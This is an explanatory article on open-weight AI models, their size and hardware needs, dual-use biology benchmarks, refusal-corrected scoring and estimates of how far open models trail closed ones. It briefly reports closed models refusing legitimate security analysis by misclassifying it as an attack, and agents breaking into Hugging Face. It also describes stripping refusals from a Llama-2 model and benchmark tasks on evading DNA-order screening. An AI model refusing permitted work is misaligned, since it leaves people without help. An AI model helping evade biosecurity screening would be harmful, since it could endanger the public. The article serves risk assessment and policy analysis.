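# Open-weight models and the spread of biology capabilities to smaller models

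## Open weights, model size and dual-use biology

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download, run and modify. A closed model stays on its developer's computers, and people can use it only through a website, an app or a programming interface (API) that the developer can monitor, restrict or shut off. Large language models of both kinds, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, have learned a good deal of biology from textbooks, papers and web pages. Some of that knowledge is dual-use, meaning that it serves legitimate research and could also help someone cause harm. The most capable models at a given time, known as frontier models, have mostly been closed. Similar skills have then appeared in open-weight models, and later in models small enough to run on an ordinary computer. How fast this happens, and how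 much it matters in a real laboratory, affects whether developers should publish weights and what governments can usefully do.

### What publishing the weights does

A language model splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the next token through a long series of multiplications and additions. Its parameters, or weights, are numbers used in those calculations. Training sets them by running the model over trillions of tokens and adjusting the weights to improve its predictions. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) stress in *Beyond the Binary*, a report from the Centre for Future Generations in Brussels, that the weights capture what the model has learned from this expensive process. Anyone who has the weights file can use the model without paying to train it.

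Publishing a model's weights does not make it open source in the older sense of the term. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none included the description of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires. Outsiders therefore cannot rebuild these models from scratch, but they can run and modify them, which is what matters for misuse.

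In a 2024 report, the US telecommunications agency NTIA described the consequences of making model weights widely available. Users can fine-tune the model (train it a little further on their own data) at a small fraction of the original cost. They can also run it on their own machines, so a hospital, for example, does not have to send patient records to an outside company. But when users run the model themselves, the developer cannot see or moderate what they do with it.

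Many of the protections around a closed model are separate programs that screen its inputs and outputs, and these are not part of the released weights. The French company Mistral released the weights of its trillion-parameter Large 4 in October 2026 (Stanciuc, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*, 2026). According to the Russian-language article *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026), Mistral warned that its API safeguards do not carry over to copies hosted by others, and that anyone hosting a copy must build their own. A licence can forbid harmful uses, but it mainly deters people who worry about being sued. Özcan and colleagues cite the alleged Chinese military use of Meta's open-weight models, which Meta's licence prohibited.

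A developer cannot take back an open-weight model after release. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, compare two OpenAI models. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its closed model GPT-4o, then restored the earlier version after outside evaluators found the new one excessively flattering and prone to encourage self-harm. OpenAI cannot do the same with its open-weight gpt-oss-120b, which had more than 3 million downloads a month when Casper and colleagues wrote. The company acknowledged at launch, in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), that it could not add safeguards or revoke access after release. A hosting site can delete its copy, which Casper and colleagues grant makes a model much harder to get, but this doesn't remove the copies people have already downloaded. Mistral distributed one of its earlier models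 over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol with no central copy to delete.

### Parameters, memory and size tiers

Developers describe a model's size by its number of parameters, but most large models of 2026 have two such numbers, the total and the number active for any one token. These are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small networks called experts. A component called a router scores the experts for every token and passes the token only to the highest scorers. In gpt-oss-120b, the router picks four of the 128 experts in each layer, and about 5.1 billion of the model's 116.8 billion parameters are active for any one token. Kimi K3, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has more experts and uses a smaller share of them. Each token goes to 16 of 896 experts, according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, and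 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters are active.

The total parameter count determines how much memory the model needs, because all the experts must be loaded in case the next token uses them. The active parameter count determines how much computation each token takes. OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b has 5.6 times the total parameters of the smaller gpt-oss-20b but only 1.4 times the active parameters. When *Is GPT-OSS Good?* (2025) timed them on matched hardware, the small model produced 178 tokens a second and the large one 128, also a ratio of 1.4. Speed probably doesn't track active parameters this closely in general, since it also depends on the chips and on how many requests they handle at once.

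The memory for the weights follows from a short formula:

memory in gigabytes = parameters in billions × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Dividing by eight converts bits to bytes, so a model of 20 billion parameters stored at 16 bits each, a common precision, takes 40 GB. Quantization, or storing each weight as a less precise number, can reduce this to 4 bits per weight and 10 GB in total, usually with some loss of quality. A model of 1.6 trillion parameters takes 800 GB at 4 bits each.

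The formula agrees well with measurements. For gpt-oss-20b, which has 20.9 billion parameters, it gives 41.8 GB at 16 bits, and *GPT-OSS-20B* (2025) measured the same amount on a data-centre chip before the model received any text. With an input of about 2,000 tokens, the peak was 43.5 GB. The increase is working memory, which grows with the length of the text and the number of simultaneous users. Nominally 4-bit downloads are somewhat larger than the formula predicts, because developers compress the experts most and keep other parts at higher precision. DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, stores the experts of its V4-Pro at 4 bits and much of the rest at 8 bits, according to SemiAnalysis' *Inference Dashboard / Model*.

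| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Weights at 4 bits | Published file size | Size tier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 20.9 billion | 3.6 billion | 10 GB | 14 GB | Personal computer |
| gpt-oss-120b | 116.8 billion | 5.1 billion | 58 GB | 65 GB | Single server |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 284 billion | 13 billion | 142 GB | 160 GB | Single server |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 800 GB | 865 GB | Multi-server cluster |
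| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 2.8 trillion | 104 billion | 1,400 GB | – | Multi-server cluster |

The DeepSeek parameter counts come from The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*, and the file sizes come from 4o4-ai's *DeepSeek V4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*.

A size tier is a group of models that need similar hardware. The personal-computer tier covers models whose weights fit in roughly 32 GB, about the memory of the best gaming graphics cards. For example, gpt-oss-20b runs on machines with as little as 16 GB. The single-server tier goes up to about 640 GB, the combined memory of eight data-centre chips with 80 GB each. Anything larger is in the multi-server cluster tier.

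The boundaries between these tiers are conventions, and they shift as hardware changes. Some desktop machines with unusually large memory can run gpt-oss-120b, if slowly. Newer data-centre chips have 141 GB of memory or more, so eight of them can hold the weights of V4-Pro, which would have needed a second server two years earlier. Anyone claiming that a capability has reached a tier should therefore state the hardware and numerical precision they assume.

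### Open does not mean small

Among the ten most downloaded open-weight text models of mid-2025, the largest was about 400 times the size of the smallest, according to Özcan and colleagues, who argued that one label should not cover such different risk profiles. The strongest open models are among the largest. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights Moonshot released in early November 2026, ranked first among open-weight models and thirteenth overall on Agent Arena, a leaderboard built from real user sessions, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*. The same article cautions that being able to download the model is far from being able to run it at home, because the weights take about 5.6 terabytes at 16-bit precision and 1.4 terabytes at 4-bit.

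Size limits who can run a model, though less than those figures suggest. People who cannot buy a server can rent one, and a server with eight 80 GB chips cost about $15 to $25 an hour in 2023. V4-Pro would fit on two of them, for $30 to $50 an hour at those prices. Renting involves a company that can close the customer's account, whereas running a model on a personal computer does not. NTIA made a related point that the effectiveness of legal takedown requests depends partly on model size, because large models are more likely than small ones to run in commercial data centres.

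### Dual-use biology and why access matters

Biologists were weighing the benefits and risks of dual-use research long before language models existed. *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models* describes decades of this work and argues that AI evaluators should prioritize capabilities that could contribute to large-scale harm, such as a pandemic. Most biological knowledge falls far outside that category. But general skills can also be misused. A model that can work out why a student's experiment failed could help someone with bad intentions in the same way, and it may be impossible to tell from the question alone who is asking.

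Concerns about AI in biology involve both general language models and specialised models trained largely on biological data such as genetic sequences and protein structures. *Dual-use artificial intelligence and biology* treats the specialised models as a separate class. The main concern about general models is that they explain, plan and troubleshoot in plain language for people without much training.

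The developer of a closed model can act against users who misuse it. In 2026 it emerged that people had used Claude in ways that could support biological weapons development. Anthropic, which makes Claude, said it had banned and reported the accounts and used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. If those users had run an open-weight model on their own hardware, no developer would have had accounts to ban. Closed access does not guarantee safety either, because users find ways around the safeguards and a developer can only act on misuse that it recognises.

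In July 2026 more than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, signed a letter asking policymakers not to prohibit open weights. They conceded "real and distinct risks" but argued that open models let more people find and fix vulnerabilities. When Hugging Face, the main site for sharing such models, investigated a break-in by OpenAI's agents, closed models refused some of the analysis because they misclassified it as an attack, so the company used open-weight models instead. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disputed the idea that open weights make safeguards easier to develop. The Hugging Face example comes from computer security and applies less directly to biology, where a defence such as a vaccine takes far longer to deploy than a software patch.

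### The 2023 warning

*Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access* (Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues, October 2023) is an influential statement of the worry about open weights and biology. It describes an exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which seventeen participants, from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology, posed as openly malicious users and tried to learn how to obtain a historical pandemic virus. They questioned two versions of Meta's Llama-2-70B, which was, according to the paper, the largest language model with public weights at the time. One was Meta's chat release, and the other was a variant that outside developers had altered so that it no longer refused.

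The study included openly malicious questions so that Meta's version, which refused them almost every time, could stand in for a future model with reliable safeguards. The altered version, which nearly always tried to help, could stand in for such a model after its weights become public. No participant gathered sufficient information in the one to three hours allowed, although one came very close. Invented citations and errors wasted much of the participants' time. Gopal and colleagues judged that the models of 2023 had "arguably" not yet reached the point where open release did more harm than good, but wrote that future models would.

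The exercise supports the first half of that argument much better than the second. It showed that people who download a published model can get around the refusals built into it. It did not measure uplift, which is how much better a person performs a task with AI help than without it, because no comparison group worked with web search alone. Gopal and colleagues anticipated this objection, saying they claimed only that a model acting as a patient tutor makes the information quicker to find and understand, not that it was otherwise unattainable. That is plausible, but they needed a comparison group to show how much quicker.

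In *Public Weights?*, jefftk (2023), a colleague of some of the paper's authors at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, liked much of the paper but thought it did not settle on a message. A commenter in the online discussion *Will releasing the weights of large language models grant* objected that the altered model had also received extra training on published virology papers, which the abstract left out. The paper does report this training and states that it did not appreciably improve accuracy.

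The following July, NTIA (2024) recommended that the US government monitor the risks of open models without mandating limits on them. According to the Benton Institute's summary, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, this monitoring would include assessing the lag between when a capability appears in leading proprietary models and when it appears in open ones.

### From closed to open, and from large to small

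A lag is the time between the first model to reach a given capability and the first model of another class to match it. NTIA's advice concerned the lag from closed to open models. Mozilla puts this lag at about four months in 2026 for general capability, but the lag for biology may be different. Once an open model catches up, the closed model's developer can still ban customers, but they can use the open model instead.

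The lag between large open models and small ones needs a separate measurement because it tracks a different loss of control. While a capable open model runs only on a cluster, most users depend on a hosting company or a rented server. Once a model that runs on a personal computer matches it, they need neither. A single figure for "open models" does not show this change, since the best open score at any date usually belongs to a very large model.

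OpenAI's two open models suggest that reducing a model's size weakens some capabilities more than others. OpenAI trained them with similar methods and released them on the same day. On a 2025 mathematics competition, without tools, gpt-oss-20b scored 91.7% and gpt-oss-120b scored 92.5%. The gap was wider on graduate-level science questions, at 71.5% and 80.1%, and on a test of realistic health conversations, at 42.5% and 57.6%. OpenAI attributed the small model's weaker results on knowledge-heavy questions to its size. Biology draws heavily on remembered facts, so a small model that nearly matches a large one in mathematics may still trail it in biology.

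## What biology benchmarks measure

The lag between two models depends heavily on the test used to measure it. A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare models released years apart. Biology benchmarks range from multiple-choice exams, which a model can pass from memory, to computer projects that take a human expert hours. A model may do very well on the exams and still fail at the projects.

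### Recall of facts

The biology part of WMDP (Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy) has 1,273 multiple-choice questions. Its creators chose material close to hazardous knowledge, because questions about the hazardous knowledge itself would have spread it. Experts score 60.5%. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) used this figure in a composite warning line for biological knowledge, and most of the models it covered had already crossed that line.

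GPQA is a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and physics. Evaluators usually run a subset called Diamond. According to *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), Diamond includes a question only if both experts who checked it answered correctly and most non-experts got it wrong. This removes many faulty questions, but those experts' scores can't serve as a fair human baseline, because the selection guarantees that they got every remaining question right. Only 19 of Diamond's 198 questions are about biology, so one extra correct answer raises the biology score by about five points, and the headline GPQA score mostly reflects chemistry and physics.

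### Troubleshooting and rare expertise

The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, measures the practical knowledge a researcher needs to work out why an experiment failed, which textbook knowledge doesn't provide. SecureBio's *AIs can provide expert-level virology assistance* describes how 68 virologists, who averaged almost six years of research experience, wrote more than 500 questions from their own laboratory work. Other experts reviewed the questions without knowing who wrote them, and SecureBio dropped any that non-experts could answer with a web search. That left 322 questions, 221 of which include an image. The test covers methods with dual-use potential but leaves out the most hazardous material.

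Expert virologists averaged 22.1%, even though SecureBio matched the questions to each expert's declared specialities. The score is low partly because the multiple-response format requires a test taker to select every correct statement and no incorrect one. Someone who judged each of five statements correctly 75% of the time would get the whole question right only about 24% of the time, assuming independent errors. The answer key also represents the consensus of several virologists, and SecureBio concluded that individual experts were worse at identifying it than expected. A model trained on the writing of the whole field may have an advantage in identifying this consensus. A model that outscores an expert on VCT matches the consensus more often than that expert does, which is useful in an adviser but doesn't show that the model is a better virologist.

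SecureBio has since built related tests. The Molecular Biology Capabilities Test (MBCT) follows the VCT model but covers everyday methods that an expert panel considered essential to any molecular biology laboratory. The Human Pathogen Capabilities Test (HPCT) covers work with a few pathogens that the panel considered especially concerning. World Class Bio (WCB) has 96 questions on knowledge that only a handful of specialists have. Test takers write free-text answers, and a grader checks each answer against a list of points it must include or avoid.

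Mueller and Donoughe (2026), in *2025 in Review*, describe MBCT, HPCT and WCB as non-public. Keeping questions private makes it harder for them to end up in a model's training data, where the model could memorise the answers, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the questions. Epoch AI complained in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* that so little is public about most biological risk evaluations that nobody outside can tell what they measure.

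### Research tasks and agents

LAB-Bench, from 2024, tested models on tasks closer to daily research, including finding facts in papers, reading figures, spotting errors in laboratory protocols and planning experiments. Its designers simplified some tasks for the models of the time, for example by offering multiple-choice answers and supplying figures without the rest of the paper. By 2026, models scored close to full marks or above humans in several of its categories.

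*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) rebuilt the test with 1,912 tasks and removed most of those concessions. A model now writes its own answer, and it may have to find the right paper before it can read the figure. For some molecular biology tasks, software checks whether the model's design would work, because many designs can be correct. Scores fell by 26 to 46 percentage points from the matching parts of LAB-Bench, depending on the model and task. The biology had changed little, so much of the earlier success must have depended on the convenient format. Models read figures and tables well when given the image, but much worse when they had to find it themselves. They also struggled to extract records from specialised databases, even with web search.

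OpenAI's *LifeSciBench* contains 750 tasks across seven kinds of scientific work, graded with rubrics written by experts. GPT-Rosalind, the best of the five models tested, passed 36.1% of the tasks. There were 171 tasks that none of the five models passed.

*ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026) tests agents, which are models that can run software, search the web and act over many steps. Eight frontier models attempted three computer tasks: designing DNA fragments that assemble into a longer sequence, writing a program for a laboratory robot, and finding a way past the screening that DNA suppliers apply to orders. A program graded each answer. The comparison group were biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience, at least a year of laboratory work in the area and two years of programming. They had up to five hours per task and could not use AI.

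The experts' mean scores were 33% on fragment design, 22% on screening evasion and 20% on the robot program. Every model beat the median expert on every task for which it gave answers. Claude Opus 4.6 had a perfect score on the fragments it agreed to design, and two other models had perfect scores on the robot program. All the models did worst on screening evasion, which has no published protocol. Liu and colleagues interpreted this as a sign that the models know established methods well but are weaker at solving new problems. The time limit probably held down some of the experts' scores, since they spent 175 hours on what appear to have been 36 attempts, or nearly five hours each. The human baseline is also based on only nine to thirteen scored attempts per task.

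SecureBio's other agent test, ABLE, has nine tasks in which a language model must operate specialised biological AI models. Mueller and Donoughe found that agents could use these tools but applied their knowledge inconsistently over a long workflow. Researchers at RAND, a US research institute, found a similar problem when they tested seven agents. According to the newsletter *Five things (July 2, 2026)*, many of the agents named the right biology tool about 80% of the time when asked directly, but all did worse when the same question came up inside a realistic workflow.

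| Benchmark | Format | Size | Human experts | High model score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP, biology part | Multiple choice | 1,273 questions | 60.5% | Above experts by 2025 |
| GPQA Diamond, all sciences | Multiple choice | 198 questions | – | 95.5% |
| VCT | Select all correct statements | 322 questions | 22.1% | 52.0% |
| MBCT | Text only, modelled on VCT | – | – | 56.2% |
| WCB | Written answers | 96 questions | – | 63.2% |
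| LifeSciBench | Written answers | 750 tasks | – | 36.1% |
| ABC-Bench | Computer work by agents | 3 tasks | 20% to 33% | 100% on two tasks |

The percentages in different rows are not comparable. Scoring 52% on VCT is a stronger result than scoring 90% on GPQA Diamond, and the human column is the table's only clue to this.

### How far scores have risen

The field's earlier baseline is *LLMs Outperform Experts on Challenging Biology Benchmarks* (Justen, 2025). Justen ran 27 models on eight biology benchmarks, ten times each. A language model picks its words partly at random, so it can pass a question on one run and fail it on the next. Averaging ten runs removes most of this noise, but it doesn't make up for a benchmark having too few questions or wrong answers in its key.

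VCT has the clearest record over time. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, from February 2024, was the first model to beat the median expert. The October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33.6%, ahead of 75% of the virologists on their own specialities. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 37.6%, and OpenAI's o3 scored 43.8%, ahead of 94% of them.

In April 2026, SecureBio tested a version of GPT-5.5 before OpenAI released it. The model scored 52.0% on VCT, the highest result SecureBio had recorded, and outscored every expert who had taken the test. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro had done this before. GPT-5.5 also scored 56.2% on MBCT, 64.7% on HPCT and 53.2% on WCB, outscoring every expert on those tests except one WCB participant who had answered only two questions.

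An individual expert is a fairly weak standard, however, because a laboratory normally has several people to consult. A team is a more realistic comparison, and the latest models had only drawn level with teams of top virologists, scoring 55% to 61% on VCT, according to Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* from May 2026.

The 55% to 61% range is also above the 52.0% that SecureBio had just called its highest score. The two sets of testers may have used different subsets of the questions or different answer formats. They may also have differed in elicitation, the use of prompts, tools or further training to bring out a model's full ability. When CAISI tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2 on mathematics without the developer's recommended prompt, scores were 5% to 10% lower. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and the ability to run code raised scores considerably on several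 kinds of biology task. A gap of a few points between two evaluators' results is therefore weak evidence about which model is better. Measuring a lag requires one evaluator to run both models in the same way.

### Item response theory

Average scores have two weaknesses for comparing models over time. They weight easy and hard questions equally, and they are not comparable between models that took different tests. Item response theory addresses both problems. Psychologists developed it for human exams, where it uses the pattern of right and wrong answers to estimate each student's ability and each question's difficulty together. CAISI used it to evaluate DeepSeek V4 Pro, treating AI models as the students and benchmark tasks as the questions.

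CAISI uses the simplest version, in which the probability of success depends only on the difference between ability and difficulty. With the points scale that CAISI uses for its charts, the formula is:

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((difficulty − ability) / 400))

Chess ratings also use the base of 10 and the 400 points. *AGI-Elo* (2025) gives the same formula for the expected result of a chess game, with the opponent's rating in place of the question's difficulty. Statisticians usually write the model with e instead of 10, and one unit on their scale equals about 174 points on this one (400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10).

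The formula is easier to use with odds, the probability of success divided by the probability of failure. The odds are 10^((ability − difficulty) / 400), so each 400-point increase in ability multiplies them by ten. If a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the odds are 1 to 1 and it succeeds half the time. If the model is 200 points above the task, the odds are the square root of ten, about 3.16 to 1, and the success rate is 3.16 / 4.16, or 76%. At 400 points above, the odds are 10 to 1 and the success rate is 10 / 11, or about 91%. A model 200 points below the task succeeds about 24% of the time.

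CAISI's estimates from spring 2026 show what a difference in rating implies. It put GPT-5.5 at 1,260 points and Claude Opus 4.6 at 999. The difference of 261 points multiplies the odds by about 4.5. On a task that Opus 4.6 solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 82% of the time, a lead of 32 percentage points. On an easier task that Opus 4.6 solves 91% of the time, GPT-5.5 should reach about 98%, and the lead shrinks to 7 points. The underlying difference in ability is the same in both cases. (These ratings combine five fields, from mathematics to computer security, and CAISI did not give a separate one for biology.)

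Fitting the statistical model means finding the abilities and difficulties that make the observed results most probable. The predictions depend only on the differences between abilities and difficulties, so the zero point of the scale is arbitrary. Because all the questions are on one scale, an AI model can be scored without answering all of them. CAISI estimated one of DeepSeek V4 Pro's computer security scores from a sample of the tasks, and it included several older benchmarks to connect older models with recent ones. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* applied the method to 192 models and more than 5,000 questions from eight safety benchmarks, and reported that 1% to 3% of the questions were enough to predict a model's performance.

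The method makes assumptions that biology tests can easily violate. CAISI's version gives each model a single ability number, so it cannot represent a model that recalls virology well but reads images badly. It also assumes that every question is equally good at telling strong models from weak ones. More flexible versions estimate this separately for each question, but they need more data. Jiang, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust Item Response Theory for AI Evaluation?*, point out that AI benchmarks often differ from the human tests that the standard methods were designed for. A school exam has thousands of students and perhaps fifty questions, whereas an AI benchmark may have thousands of questions and a few dozen models, many of them with similar levels of ability. CAISI fitted its general ratings on 35 models. Far fewer models have taken the agent tests in biology, so a rating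 based only on those tests would be rough.

### Saturation and the tasks that still separate models

A benchmark is saturated when leading models score so high that it no longer separates them. GPQA Diamond was saturated by mid-2026. CAISI measured 90.9% for Claude Opus 4.8, 92.9% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview and 95.5% for GPT-5.5, each with a standard error of 1.5 to 2 points. The same three models scored 60.7%, 80.1% and 78.0% on a private programming benchmark, so they clearly differed in ability. An open-weight model that scores 91% on GPQA Diamond has matched Opus 4.8 on that test, but the test could not have detected much of a lag.

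In the version of item response theory above, the information that a single question provides about a model's ability is proportional to P × (1 − P). This product is largest, at 0.25, when the model has an even chance of success. For a question 800 points below the model's ability, P is about 99% and the product is about 0.01, so it takes about 25 such questions to provide as much information as one well-matched question. Very hard questions also provide little information, because if a model always fails them, we learn only that its ability is below their level.

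People also use "saturated" more loosely, for any benchmark on which models have passed the experts. Epoch AI wrote that the publicly described biology benchmarks "have all rapidly saturated", including those designed to capture practical laboratory skill. By April 2026, VCT was saturated only in this looser sense. The best model had passed every individual expert but still got almost half the questions wrong, and the test could still be used to rank models. There may be less room above 52% than the score range suggests. While testing models on VCT, SecureBio found a few questions on which several AIs consistently disagreed with the experts' answer key. If the key is wrong on some of them, a perfect model would score below 100%, and the benchmark will saturate earlier.

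The most direct study of saturation in biology benchmarks is RAND's *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee et al., 2026), which examines what benchmark data can reveal about new AI abilities. It combines item response theory with a taxonomy for interpreting the results. The taxonomy is useful because the statistics can show that a task is difficult and informative, but not what success on it would mean for someone working in a laboratory.

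They found that many of the benchmark tasks are no longer informative. A "discriminating frontier" of tasks still separates models, and recent gains are concentrated in difficult tasks that they consider relevant to real-world risk. An average score can therefore understate recent progress. Suppose a benchmark has 100 questions and every recent model answers the same 70 correctly. If a new model raises the success rate on the other 30 by 40 points, from 20% to 60%, the overall score rises by only 12 points, from 76% to 88%.

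The same arithmetic affects comparisons between open and closed models. On the full benchmark, an open-weight model at 76% looks close to a closed one at 88%, although it solves only a third as many of the hard questions. Old, easy tasks therefore tend to understate how far open models lag behind closed ones. Reporting results on the informative tasks separately would fix much of this. The argument is weaker on the link between those tasks and actual danger, because Ellison and colleagues describe the tasks' relevance as theorised, and benchmark scores cannot confirm it.

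### Refusals

Models trained to decline hazardous requests also decline some test questions. Benchmarks usually count a refusal as a wrong answer, even when the model could have answered correctly, so the score can understate the model's capability.

Refusal-corrected scoring leaves out the refused questions and reports accuracy on the rest. The two scores are related by a simple formula:

uncorrected score = corrected score × (1 − refusal rate)

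On WCB, GPT-5.4 refused about 16% of the questions and got 57.2% of the others right. Counting refusals as wrong would lower its score to about 48% (57.2% × 0.84). GPT-5.5 refused 4.9% and scored 53.2%. GPT-5.4 therefore scores higher than GPT-5.5 when refusals are excluded, but lower when they are counted as wrong. A reader who saw only scores that count refusals as wrong would wrongly conclude that OpenAI's models had improved on this test.

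The correction assumes that a model would have done equally well on the questions it refused. The scores can't confirm this, and refused questions probably differ from the others, since models refuse the ones that look most hazardous. But the error has limits. GPT-5.4's true WCB score is between 48%, if it would have failed every question it refused, and 64%, if it would have answered them all correctly. The width of this range always equals the refusal rate, and at 16% the corrected score is still useful. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of HPCT and did better than GPT-5.5 on the few questions it answered, but its true score on the whole test could be almost anything. SecureBio marks such results with a warning sign on its charts. GPT-5.4 also beat GPT-5.5 on HPCT after correction, but it had refused 35% of the questions.

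Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 refused every attempt at ABC-Bench's agent task on DNA screening, even though Liu and colleagues had worded the prompt to hide its purpose. Because these models gave no answers, their scores on that task can't be corrected to show their capability. The open-weight models in the study rarely refused, so a ranking by uncorrected score would have placed them above some of the strongest closed models. Anyone using that ranking to measure how far open models lag behind closed ones would have concluded that open models had caught up or moved ahead.

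In long tasks, a model can also refuse and still give part of the answer. GPT-5.5 refused 23% of the screening attempts wholly or in part, yet it usually still submitted a partly correct answer. On one ABLE task it stated a refusal in every run but still earned points, because it then researched a supposedly safer alternative that met many of the original criteria. Discarding these runs loses evidence of the model's ability, and scoring them zero understates that ability.

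Testers can avoid part of the problem by asking the developer for a less guarded version of the model. SecureBio tested GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's external biology filter switched off and saw no refusals on VCT or MBCT. CAISI also disabled the external safeguards of closed models for its capability tests, but did not remove the refusal behavior the models had learned in training. Outside researchers who use the public version of a closed model seldom have this option, so their scores for it are more likely to be too low.

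## How far open-weight models trail closed ones

Estimates of how far open-weight models trail closed ones in 2026 range from about three to eight months. Several of these estimates concern the same open-weight model, but evaluators use different tests and disagree about what counts as catching up. Very few have measured the lag in biology, and their results are too limited to give a specific figure. The lag in general ability or computer security is only a rough guide to the lag in biology.

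### Calculating a lag

An evaluator runs the open-weight model and a series of closed models on the same tests and estimates the ability of each. The next step is to find the first closed model that was at least as able as the open one. The rest is subtraction:

lag = release date of the open-weight model − release date of the first closed model with at least that ability

Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI rated the model with item response theory and found its overall ability similar to that of GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released on December 11, 2025, about six months (187 days) before GLM-5.2. CAISI also fitted a separate scale for computer security. On that scale, GLM-5.2 matched Claude Opus 4.6, which was released on February 5, 2026, a little over four months (131 days) before GLM-5.2.

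The formula counts the lag from the first closed model to reach a given level, because later closed models may score about the same. DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, scores 800 on CAISI's scale. GPT-5.4 mini, a cheaper closed model released a month earlier, scores 749, which CAISI calls similar. Comparing the two would give a lag of about a month, but it would only show that OpenAI was still releasing models of this ability in the spring. GPT-5 had reached the same level in August 2025, so CAISI put V4 Pro about eight months behind.

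Closed models come out at intervals, and an open model's score often falls between those of two closed models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on April 20, 2026, scores 151.6 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. GPT-5, released on August 7, 2025, scores 150.0, and Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released on November 18, 2025, scores 153.5. Closed models therefore passed K2.6's level after August 7 and no later than November 18. The formula counts from Gemini 3 Pro, which gives a lag of five months. An evaluator who counted from the model with the closer score would use GPT-5 and report a lag of more than eight months. CAISI words its findings in terms of similarity, so its lags may be somewhat longer than the formula would give.

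The release date of the open model can also be ambiguous. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). For the risks of open weights, the later date is the right one, because until then Z.ai could still decide not to release them. Two weeks is a substantial part of a three-month lag, though not of an eight-month one.

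### The published estimates

CAISI's evaluation of V4 Pro covered computer security, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. CAISI weighted the five fields equally and gave every model the same agent software and token budget. It compared American models with Chinese ones, which in practice is close to comparing closed models with open ones, since the strongest open-weight models it tested were Chinese.

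At the current pace, models improve a lot in eight months. GPT-5.5 came out in the same month as V4 Pro and has 1,260 points, 460 more than V4 Pro. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time.

Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) has looked only at computer security. In its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, the models attempted 70 short tasks, five times each, and several longer exercises that involved attacking a simulated network step by step. On the short tasks, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, released four months earlier. On the main network exercise, it got about as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. UK AISI reported a lag of 4 to 7 months, down from a lag of 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025.

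That range seems to leave out one of UK AISI's own results. V4 Pro matched the five-month-old Opus 4.5 on the short tasks, but on the network exercise it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months old and was not at the frontier in computer security even when new. V4 Pro's lag on that exercise must therefore be more than seven months. UK AISI treats the network exercises as weaker evidence because it has fewer of them.

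Epoch AI estimates a shorter lag for general ability. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model trailed the closed frontier by four months on average, compared with three months in Epoch's earlier analysis of January 2023 to October 2025. In computer security, Epoch's *Open-weight models* puts GLM-5.3, the leading open model on its index for that field in October 2026, 6 to 7 months behind. It also gives a lag of about 7 months on a test of visual and spatial reasoning that uses photographs of half-built IKEA furniture.

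*How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) gives the shortest estimate for GLM-5.2. It applies the formula above to the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that compares models. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index, matching GPT-5.4, which was 3.4 months older. The best closed model at the time scored 60.

| Evaluator | Open-weight model | Tests | Closed model matched | Lag |
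|---|---|---|---|---|
| yaroslavvb | GLM-5.2 | General index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
| Epoch AI | Best available, January to May 2026 | General index | Changes over time | 4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | General, four fields | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro | General, five fields | GPT-5 | 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2 | Computer security | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Security, short tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
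| UK AISI | GLM-5.2 | Security, network exercise | Claude Opus 4.5 | 7 months |
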